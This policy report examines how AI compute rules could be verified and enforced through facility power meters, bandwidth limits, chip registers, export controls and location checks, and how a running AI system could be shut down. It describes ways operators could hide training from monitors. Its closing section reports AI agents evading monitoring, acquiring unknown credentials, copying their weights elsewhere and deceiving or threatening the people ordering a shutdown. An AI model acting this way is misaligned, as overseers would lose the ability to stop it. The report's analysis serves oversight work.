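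The most effective disguise tested was to vary the amount of work in each training step. This hid the training in 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but the program still caught 87 per cent of such runs within a day. It also made learning less efficient, so the operator needed 93 per cent more compute to get an equally good model. Even so, if the 10,000 chips in the earlier example used their 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP this way, the model would be as good as one from an undisguised run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

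This evidence is weaker than the evidence from single chips because all the facility readings were simulated. In the main simulations, the training run also accounted for 90 per cent of the AI equipment's peak power. A run on a tenth of the chips would produce a much fainter signal, although an overseer could put meters on smaller parts of the site. Some ordinary work, such as answering a large batch of stored requests, has a similar rhythm. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, and an operator might legitimately install them to protect the grid from sudden swings in demand.

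### Why a power meter cannot count FLOP

A power meter that can detect training still doesn't show how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked how much hidden work an operator could do at a given power reading. The energy needed for one operation depends on the chip's voltage, the data and the precision of the numbers, all of which the operator controls. An operator could do its declared work as efficiently as possible, claim that the work needed more energy than it did, and use the difference for hidden work.

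The researchers measured these effects on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the machine could have done at full speed. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work might use less precise numbers, which the chips process faster. This is a cautious upper limit, but the researchers also found a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent.

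Adding strict conditions, including re-running the declared work, reduced the limit to 5.9 per cent. If that figure also held for H100s, the cluster of 100,000 could still hide about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, more than four times the EU threshold. Power readings are therefore much more useful for recognising a forbidden activity than for measuring the amount of an allowed one.

### Limits on the network

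An overseer could instead make large-scale training impractical by restricting how fast chips can communicate. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into "pods" of perhaps 128 chips each. The chips in a pod could exchange data freely, but each pod's connection to the outside would be very slow. Text inference would still work, because each pod can run its own copy of the model and only needs to send out text.

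A pod that writes 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, needs a connection of about 3 megabits a second, so a limit of 10 megabits a second would be more than enough. To train a model with 671 billion weights across several pods, each pod would have to send updates of about 1.3 terabytes, at two bytes per weight. At the 10-megabit limit, a single exchange would take more than 12 days.

This check is attractive because it works with existing chips and does not require anyone to read code. Inspectors would have to examine the cables and network equipment, and install cameras to make sure nobody changed them. The main drawback is that the check would make some legitimate work impossible, such as generating video, which requires much more data than text.

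Better methods of distributed training could weaken the limit. DiLoCo already lets sites train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges, and compressing the updates to a quarter of their size would reduce the 12 days to about three. Pods too small to train a frontier model alone could still fine-tune one. A regulator would have to set the limit with a wide margin and lower it as methods improved.

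Network taps would provide more detail by recording a random sample of the data that the chips exchange. Trusted computers would then compare the sample with what the declared work should have produced. Operators could add some versions to existing equipment, but the strongest would require new hardware around the chips. Taps are far more intrusive than bandwidth limits because the data they copy can include parts of the model.

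### Repeating some of the declared work

An overseer can check that a declared training run happened by repeating parts of it. The operator saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the code, the data and the settings. The overseer picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the weights saved at the start of each one, and checks whether the result approximately matches the next saved weights.

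Suppose the record has 1,000 intervals and a tenth of them are false. Repeating 30 intervals would have a 96 per cent chance of revealing at least one false one (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only one in a hundred were false, the chance would be 26 per cent. Thirty intervals are 3 per cent of the run, so checking a run the size of Grok 4's this way would take as much computing as about 4,400 H100s can do in 100 days.

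Both parties have to trust the data centre that repeats the work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the overseer supplies and guards the computers, while the operator controls the surrounding room. The operator can search people as they leave and block radio signals, and only a small amount of information, such as "pass" or "fail", comes out. Nobody has yet built such a facility for rival states.

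Repeating work has two further weaknesses. An operator might invent a record that passes the test without having done the training, and researchers are still developing ways to detect this. Even a perfect match shows only that the declared work happened, so the overseer still needs power readings or some other measurement to show that the chips had no time for other work.

### Records kept by the chips

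A chip could in principle keep its own records. Secure boot, a security feature, ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software. This software could sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also suggests meters on the chip that count clock cycles or other signs of activity, to help track how much compute is used.

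Records like these would give the most complete view of a chip's work, and might help detect small-scale use of a frontier model, which analogue sensors would probably miss. But the party being monitored has possession of the chip. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module made by Intel. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

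Scher and Thiergart prefer to begin with a separate secure processor beside the AI chip. Both would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the AI chip if anyone tampers with it. This would avoid redesigning the AI chip, but the processor and the enclosure do not yet exist in a form that rival states would trust.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores what an overseer could learn without trusting the chip or the computer that controls it. Its tests check whether timing and memory delays change when a chip is busy with other work. The results can suggest that a chip is in use, which might expose a supposedly idle cluster, but they do not show what the chip is being used for.

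### Where training and inference overlap

An overseer with a perfect classifier could still fail to recognise some training, because developers no longer do all of it in one large, separate run. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so the classifier would have labelled four-fifths of the compute for INTELLECT-2 as inference. To recognise all the compute as training, the overseer would have to know that the answers were used to train the model and not sent to customers.

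Training also includes many experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and other research, not the final training runs of released models. A detector would correctly report training throughout OpenAI's research clusters, but a regulator could not tell from this whether the company was doing a thousand experiments of 10²³ FLOP each or one run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

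Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their study of facility meters. If a site is allowed to do some training, their program will also detect the permitted runs, and identifying the ones that are too large would require energy measurements, which bound computation only weakly. Detectors are much more useful at a site whose operator has declared that it does only inference, because any training there is a violation. A government could require developers to keep inference on separate clusters, but developers would then lose the freedom to move chips between research and serving customers as demand changes.

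*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that the distinction between types of workload may eventually stop being a reliable basis for rules, as developers get more capability from inference and fine-tuning. A regulator could respond by counting all the compute a developer uses, whatever its purpose. Developers would then gain nothing by relabelling their workloads, but a limit on the total would restrict ordinary customer service along with frontier research. None of the classifiers can detect whether permitted inference is harmful, either. A chip's activity may look much the same whether it is being used to write software for a customer or to plan an attack on a computer network.

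### Privacy and inspectors

Developers have good reasons to resist these checks. Their weights and code are very valuable to competitors, and the data on their chips may include customers' private conversations. A device that an overseer attaches to a cluster could also be used for espionage or sabotage.

One way to protect confidential information is to collect less data. Rahman and Tajdari stress that their counters reveal temperature and power draw but no code, weights or training data. That is reassuring for readings taken once a second, but faster sensors may reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp mention research in which attackers recovered a model's structure and weights from physical measurements. Baker and his colleagues therefore want both parties to examine every sensor's design and limit how much data can leave it.

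A second answer is to have a computer process the secret data and output only a conclusion. With Confidential Computing, a feature of some recent AI chips, several parties can supply encrypted data to a program they have all approved, and a signature from the chip confirms which program produced the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. But the feature is only as secure as the chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a major state.

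Cryptography could reduce the need to trust the chip. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator can show that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the computation needed to prove a matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, grows only in proportion to the size of the matrix. But the operator must also commit cryptographically to the model's weights and open that commitment repeatedly, which can take longer than the rest of the proof. Most specialised hardware for such proofs was built to speed up other steps. As with repeating the work, a valid proof of one job does not show that the chips did no others.

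Inspectors who read the code do not need this technology. They can distinguish an experiment from a final run, ask where the output of an inference job goes, and demand an explanation when a sensor raises an alarm. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. A government could require companies on its own territory to admit inspectors, and could punish any inspector who leaked what they saw. Inspections would mainly require skilled staff, whom governments would have to hire in competition with the companies they inspect.

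Checking chip use is much harder for foreign inspectors. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures a state would guard its AI code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Such a state might still accept bandwidth limits, which inspectors can check by looking at cables.

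## The chip supply chain as a point of control

Premise 5 is that authorities can deny new chips to those who break the rules. The United States has tried to deny new chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies probably have much less compute as a result. Authorities can therefore restrict the supply of new chips, although some still get through. These restrictions do little about the chips companies have already installed, which could support more than a hundred training runs the size of Grok 4's at once.

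### From design to server

Most companies that design AI chips don't manufacture them. Nvidia is the largest designer, but its share has probably fallen. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales of AI compute have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. At that rate, about 12 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) sold by the end of 2025 were sold that year, and 2026 sales would be about 30 million, including about 8 million in the third quarter. Broadcom, the American company that supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100e in that quarter, so Nvidia can have supplied at most about three-quarters of the world's new AI compute. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of a narrower market, data-centre graphics processors.

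Nvidia, Google and Amazon rely on TSMC to make their leading chips. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML sells. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC or a specialist packager joins the processor and memory into one unit, and another company builds several of these units into a server.

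| Step | Leading companies | Main location | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom, Amazon | United States | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Netherlands, United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Taiwan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC and specialist packagers | Taiwan | Taiwan, United States |
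| Servers | Assemblers such as Foxconn and Super Micro | Taiwan, United States and elsewhere | Country of assembly, United States |

A customer who loses access to one of these suppliers can't easily find another. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that the leading American AI chips compete for the same scarce manufacturing inputs. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as the binding constraint on new AI compute this year, and new factories take years to build.

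The United States appears in every row because of its "foreign direct product" rules. Under these rules, US export law can cover an item made entirely abroad, with no American parts, if it was made using American designs, software or equipment. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a December 2024 rule extended this to foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American-made chip, and exporters must presume that every foreign chipmaking tool contains one. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

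Legal authority over a foreign company is less effective without its government's cooperation. The Match Act, a bill in Congress, would have US officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools before imposing American controls on the allies' companies. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that lawmakers softened the ban to let companies service the machines with US permission. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China.

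### New chips and installed chips

If governments had stopped all production of AI chips at the end of 2025, the stock of chips would have stopped growing, but no model would have stopped running and no developer would have had to interrupt a training run. The chips already sold, equivalent to 20 million H100s, would have remained. Repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days takes 145,000 H100 equivalents, or 0.7 per cent of that stock.

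Chip failures would reduce the stock slowly. There seem to be no good public figures for how many AI chips fail permanently each year. If 10 per cent did, nearly 12 million H100e would still work after five years, and the stock would take 47 years to fall below 145,000. Even at 20 per cent a year, that would take 22 years.

Obsolescence would help even less. According to the Institute for Progress, generations of AI chips have been used to train frontier models for roughly four years. But owners retire working chips mostly because better ones are available. If nobody were making better chips, owners would have good reason to keep and repair the ones they had.

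If chip production stopped, better algorithms would still make the remaining chips more useful. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year while 10 per cent of chips failed, the number of models of that capability that the stock could train would grow by a factor of 2.7 each year (3 × 0.9). If production kept growing at its present rate, the factor would be about 7.5 (3 × 2.5). Stopping production would therefore greatly slow this growth but not end it.

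*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) is more optimistic about a "chip production moratorium". It argues that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet, and that stopping production soon might delay such AI by decades, perhaps even without controls on existing chips or research. Chip factories are large, expensive and fragile, and rival states could easily confirm a shutdown.

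Cutting off the supply of new chips would delay dangerous AI for long only if algorithms improved slowly. If dangerous AI required 100 times as much compute as existing chips could provide, algorithms that became three times as efficient each year would close the gap in a little over four years. Progress might slow once researchers could no longer get more chips for experiments, but it would have to slow a great deal for the delay to last decades.

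### The export rules on China

The United States decides which chips to control mainly by their "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, well above the limit of 4,800 in the October 2023 rules. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) explains that the rules also covered chips above 1,600 if their performance was high enough relative to their area. Otherwise a buyer could have combined many smaller chips to match a banned one.

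In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, relaxed the rules for some chips, including Nvidia's H200. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. It limits shipments of a product to China to half the volume sold for use in the United States. Sellers must also show that the orders will not take factory capacity away from American customers, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes these terms as hard to audit once the chips are in China.

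So far, the relaxation seems to have had little effect. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). China discourages its companies from buying American chips, though it has made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. In November Nvidia said it had stopped selling H200s under licence. It still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to China and the surrounding region in the three months to October.

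A Chinese company doesn't need to import chips if it can rent them abroad. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 therefore requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That equals 750 H100s at 16,000 TPP each, enough to run 46 copies of a leading open model. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that work as a single pool. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that if a foreign data centre's operator will not identify its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation.

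The new rule also covers some chips that are already installed. If an operator starts renting them to a restricted customer above the limit, the change of use requires authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, or they risk losing access to new chips. Losing access would be serious because the market is growing so fast. An operator that went without new chips for a year while the world's stock grew 2.5x would see its share of the world's compute fall by 60 per cent. Control over new chips therefore gives a government some leverage over installed ones, as long as their owner wants more chips.

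A court might not uphold all of the rule. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it the authority it now claims. Congress has not passed that bill.

These rules cover exports and foreign data centres, so the US government could not use them to deny chips to an American developer that broke a rule on AI training. Denying chips to a domestic developer would require a different legal basis, but it would be easier to enforce than export controls, since very few American companies buy chips by the hundred thousand and Nvidia knows all of them.

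### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best available estimate of chip smuggling to China, a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, as reported in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025).

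Trade records provide some independent evidence of chip smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The American non-profit C4ADS has traced several routes by which export-restricted Nvidia chips are sold. Chinese universities buy them as small parts of large contracts, traders send them through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia, and shell companies hide who the buyer is. The shell companies account for the largest amounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

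The most prominent case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a former executive helped send at least $7.5 billion of chips to Chinese companies. At $30,000 a chip, that would be up to 250,000 H100s, more than Grok 4's training run needed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said Nvidia counted all its chips there. American and Singaporean authorities are still investigating.

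Huang has also told shareholders that data centres built from smuggled chips are a dead end, because such large systems need trusted parts and continuing support (The Next Web, 2026). Lack of support probably makes a large cluster less reliable. But if Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, buyers have acquired hundreds of thousands of these chips over several years, and they probably would not have kept buying them if the chips did not work.

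Whether this much smuggling means the controls have failed depends on their purpose. The median estimate of 660,000 H100e is only about 3 per cent of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so the controls could still keep China well behind the United States. But it is also four and a half times what is needed to repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days. If the aim were to prevent anyone from training a particular dangerous model, smuggling on this scale would defeat it.

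### A register of chips

Governments would be more likely to catch smugglers if they knew who was supposed to have each chip. A chip register would list every chip's serial number, owner and location from the day it left the factory, and owners would have to report each sale or move. Barnett considers tracking new chips much easier than tracking those already sold, because so few factories make chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis rate shipment tracking as technically ready.

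A register lets an inspector look for missing chips by checking a small sample. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 registered chips and has secretly sold 500 of them. An inspector who asks to see 60 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The inspector also has to check that the chips are genuine, since a smuggler could leave labelled dummies behind.

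A register would also help officials decide whom to call in an emergency. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from the research centre CSET (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), points out that to order a shutdown, officials need to know where the incident originates and who controls the means of stopping it. A register would identify the chips' owner, but officials would still have to ask the owner which customer was using them.

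Parts of a register of AI chips already exist. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies there are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports detailing the products. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). No country seems to keep a complete register of the AI chips on its territory, and chips already smuggled would be missing from any new one.

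### Location checks

A chip could also report where it is. Satellite positioning works poorly inside a data centre, and an owner could fake the signal, so most proposals rely on the time that messages take to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds,

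maximum distance = 200,000 km × t ÷ 2.

A chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is within 500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Repeating the test from several servers narrows down the chip's location.

Timing works well for identifying the region a chip is in, but poorly for identifying the building. Cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays, so a chip is usually much closer to the server than the maximum distance calculated from the timing. Distinguishing a chip in Hong Kong from one in neighbouring Shenzhen, for example, would require a server very near the chip and an unusually direct connection.

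Timing a chip's replies to a server can show that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply could mean either that the chip is far away or that the network is congested. Owners can add delay but cannot make signals travel faster, so routing messages through another country would not make a distant chip look near. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make it look near by having a machine close to the server answer in its place. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, so regulators would have to treat a failure to reply as a reason to inspect, even though some unresponsive chips would be broken or in storage.

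Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that owners could route location signals through proxies, that tracking features would give hackers a new target, and that honest companies would bear most of the cost. Proxies are a serious problem for systems that trust a network address, but much less so for a timing test that uses a key stored in the chip. His better argument is that location reveals little by itself. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or training a model for a Chinese one, and a location check cannot show which.

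Nvidia already has software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install an open-source program on their servers, which sends readings to a service that Nvidia runs. The software estimates location from communication delays, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. It works on Nvidia's last three generations of chips, but only the latest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can prove cryptographically that they are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H100 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation, which lacks this ability. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, notes that the software cannot disable a chip and doubts that a voluntary tool would do much against smuggling.

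Use of the software is becoming less voluntary. In November 2026 cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require all non-American neoclouds to use the software. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties for non-compliance. The software covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each were as fast as 2.5 H100s, together they would provide only about 1 per cent of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

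The Chip Security Act would make this a legal duty. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026 by 42 votes to none, though ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that it did not require companies to adopt tracking technology or a remote shut-off. The version now attached to the annual defence bill would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. By early December leaders in both chambers had agreed to include it, along with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

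### Usage limits and licences that lapse

A chip could also enforce rules on its own use. For instance, it might be unable to connect to more than a certain number of other chips, which would hinder large training runs much as a limit on network bandwidth would.

An expiring licence would go further by letting a chip run only while it had an allowance, perhaps 30 days of work. The chip would need a signed message from a regulator or the manufacturer to get more. If the issuer stopped sending these messages and renewal dates were evenly spread, half the chips would stop within 15 days and the rest within 30. This would solve the problem of silent chips, because a chip that a smuggler disconnected would soon stop working.

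It would also give the issuer enormous power. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and a fault in the renewal system could stop chips used by hospitals and banks as well as those used by AI developers. A shorter allowance would let the regulator stop chips sooner but leave less time to repair a fault.

Nvidia opposes building any kill switch into its chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". A licensing system could be public rather than secret, but Nvidia's concern that hackers would attack it is reasonable. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that foreign customers may prefer other suppliers if they associate American chips with built-in enforcement. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over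 claims that its H20 chips could track users or be shut down remotely.

In 2025, Barnett and his two co-authors gave both controls built into chips and location tracking in hardware a "low" readiness rating, meaning that not even working prototypes existed. Nvidia's software has since made simple location checks practical, but nobody has shown that a licence on a chip can withstand an owner who has years to attack it.

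Even a perfect design would apply only to new chips. If every chip sold from January 2027 had a lapsing licence and sales kept growing 2.5x a year, 60 per cent of the world's AI compute would have the feature within a year and 84 per cent within two. Chips sold earlier, equivalent to about 50 million H100s, would not have it. They would be enough for more than 300 clusters the size of the one that trained Grok 4, and every year of delay would add to them.

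### Chinese chips and the memory shortage

Huawei makes China's main alternative to American chips, and its output for now depends mostly on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it can get. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even after using stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory. With Chinese-made HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, when the main limit would become the weaker performance of Huawei's chips, which would still be three or four years behind Nvidia's.

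The Council on Foreign Relations finds that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and expects them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. According to Huawei's plans, its new chip for 2026 would be less powerful than its best existing one.

A small share of a large market can still be a lot of compute. If Nvidia sold three-quarters of the 30 million H100e estimated for 2026, 4 per cent of its sales would be 900,000 H100e. Huawei's output could be well below this limit and still be enough to repeat Grok 4's training run. The controls may therefore keep China from matching the United States but not from reaching a fixed level of capability.

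Chinese companies also have access to more compute than they own. ChinaTalk estimated the total at about 2.7 million H100e by adding up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented Western compute. It got about 2.8 million by estimating how much compute Chinese users need. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the close agreement may be a coincidence.

### Do the controls preserve the chokepoint or destroy it?

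Supporters of the controls argue that China's difficulties prove the chokepoint works. Feith points out that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* reports that of 103 AI models Chinese developers created in one year, 100 were trained on American hardware. This shows that the developers depended heavily on American chips, but also that the controls had not stopped them from getting them.

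Critics reply that each restriction gives China another reason to build its own supply chain. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Beijing has told data-centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers and chip factories to buy half their tools at home. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60 per cent and that Chinese makers have delivered 1.65 million AI chips. The controls also cost American toolmakers sales that could fund research. Asia Society's *Rethinking the small yard high fence* argues that the controls will cripple these companies.

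The critics are probably right about China's motives, but China cannot quickly produce HBM or lithography machines, however motivated it is. Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, so losing Nvidia as a competitor does little to raise its output while memory is scarce. China was also trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before 2022. If Epoch AI's forecast is right, the chokepoint will remain strong until about 2028, then weaken as Chinese memory production grows. A policy could therefore rely on it to deny chips for a few years, but not for decades.

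The critics' argument also applies more to chips than to the tools for making them. Selling Nvidia chips to China would take customers from Huawei, whereas selling lithography machines would help China make its own chips. A government that wanted to keep China dependent on foreign chips might therefore allow chip sales and block tool sales. But it could not use that dependence to recall chips already sold, and each sale would add to a stock that could remain in use for many years.

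## How a running AI system can be stopped

Denying someone new chips does not stop a model that is already running. Premise 6 is that somebody can stop the machines before the harm is done or the model has moved elsewhere. Stopping them is fairly easy if the company that controls the model knows about the problem and wants to shut the model down. It is much harder if outsiders have to force a shutdown, and may be impossible if copies are running in places nobody knows about.

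Emergency shutdown systems are common in other industries, and Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with those that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become dangerous. But a refinery stays in one place and its managers know which valves to close, whereas an AI agent, a model that takes actions on computers, can operate through machines that belong to many organisations.

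Colgan and colleagues study "loss of control", in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition comes from a 2025 RAND study of emergency preparedness by Somani and colleagues. Colgan and colleagues distinguish loss of control from misuse and ordinary system failure because in those cases the authorities can order an owner to act.

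### Six ways to stop a system

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps, ending with the least precise and most damaging. The actors and reasons for failure in the table below are theirs, but the times and losses are rough estimates that assume whoever has to act is willing.

| Rung | Who acts | How fast | What else is lost | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer or the company using the model | Seconds to weeks | Almost nothing | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
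| 2. Voluntary network disconnection, revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | Minutes to hours | Other work that uses the same accounts or connections | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Model shutdown | Developer | Minutes to hours | Service to all the model's users | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Facility shutdown | Data-centre operator | Minutes to hours | Other work on the same machines or in the same building | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
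| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, data-centre operator | Hours to days | Other customers' connections | One missed connection is enough |
| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Minutes to cut, hours or days to take effect | Power to other customers on the same line | Backup power, or copies abroad |

Someone has to notice the problem before anyone can use the other five rungs. Colgan and colleagues say tests suggest that AI agents may be able to evade monitoring. OpenAI now uses an AI monitor to watch its agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. The company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

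Automatic shutdown would be faster than waiting for a manager, but it would act on false alarms. If a monitor checked a million agent sessions a day and wrongly stopped one in 10,000, it would interrupt 100 sessions a day. A company could tolerate that if each alarm stopped only one agent, but not if each alarm shut down the whole model. So developers will probably automate the narrow measures first and leave the broad ones to people.

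An administrator can cut off an AI agent's access to a computer system by revoking its credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that let it in. Revoking a credential takes seconds, but the administrator has to know that it exists, and agents in tests have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators. Disconnecting the agent's machines from the network does not require a list of its credentials. It also leaves the machines running, so investigators can examine their memory.

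To shut down a model, its developer stops the programs that run it. Representative Ted Lieu has proposed a kill switch that would work this way. According to DW, the company would disable or throttle several technical processes rather than use a physical switch. A shutdown can affect more users than an order covers. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off every user to comply with an order that concerned only foreign nationals. A developer may also need help from other companies that run its models, such as Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's.

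The operator of a data centre can switch off the agent's servers without the developer's help. A leading open model needs about 16 chips, which draw roughly 20 kilowatts at 1.25 kilowatts each. That is a thousandth of the power in a 20-megawatt building. If the operator knows which racks the agent is using, it can switch off only those. Otherwise, it would have to shut down far more of the building, and nearly all the lost work would belong to other customers.

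Forcing internet companies to disconnect a data centre is slower because large sites usually have connections from several carriers. The authorities would have to reach every carrier, and an agent could use any link left open to continue an attack or send out a copy of itself. A terabyte of weights takes 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits a second, the limit discussed earlier for groups of chips that do only text inference. A permanent limit on outgoing data could therefore help in an emergency even if nobody reacted quickly, as long as the agent could not get around it.

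Feldgoise and colleagues emphasise that different incidents call for different measures. If someone is misusing a model through a company's commercial service, the company can block that person's network address, restrict their access to the model, or block the software they use to connect the model to other tools. If an agent has escaped a test environment without its operator's knowledge, several organisations may have to take broader measures together. Measures at each level can also be narrow or broad, so a carrier can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them. Officials would have to choose the least disruptive measure that works, then verify that it has worked.

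### Why cutting the power is weak

Cutting the power becomes relevant only if the other measures fail. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or be unable to stop the system. The agent might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. People might take too long to agree that they had lost control.

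The four failures would be very unlikely to happen together if they were independent, but a capable agent could try to cause them. It could deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, show them false records, or take over the computers that would carry out the order. Colgan and colleagues consider grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop".

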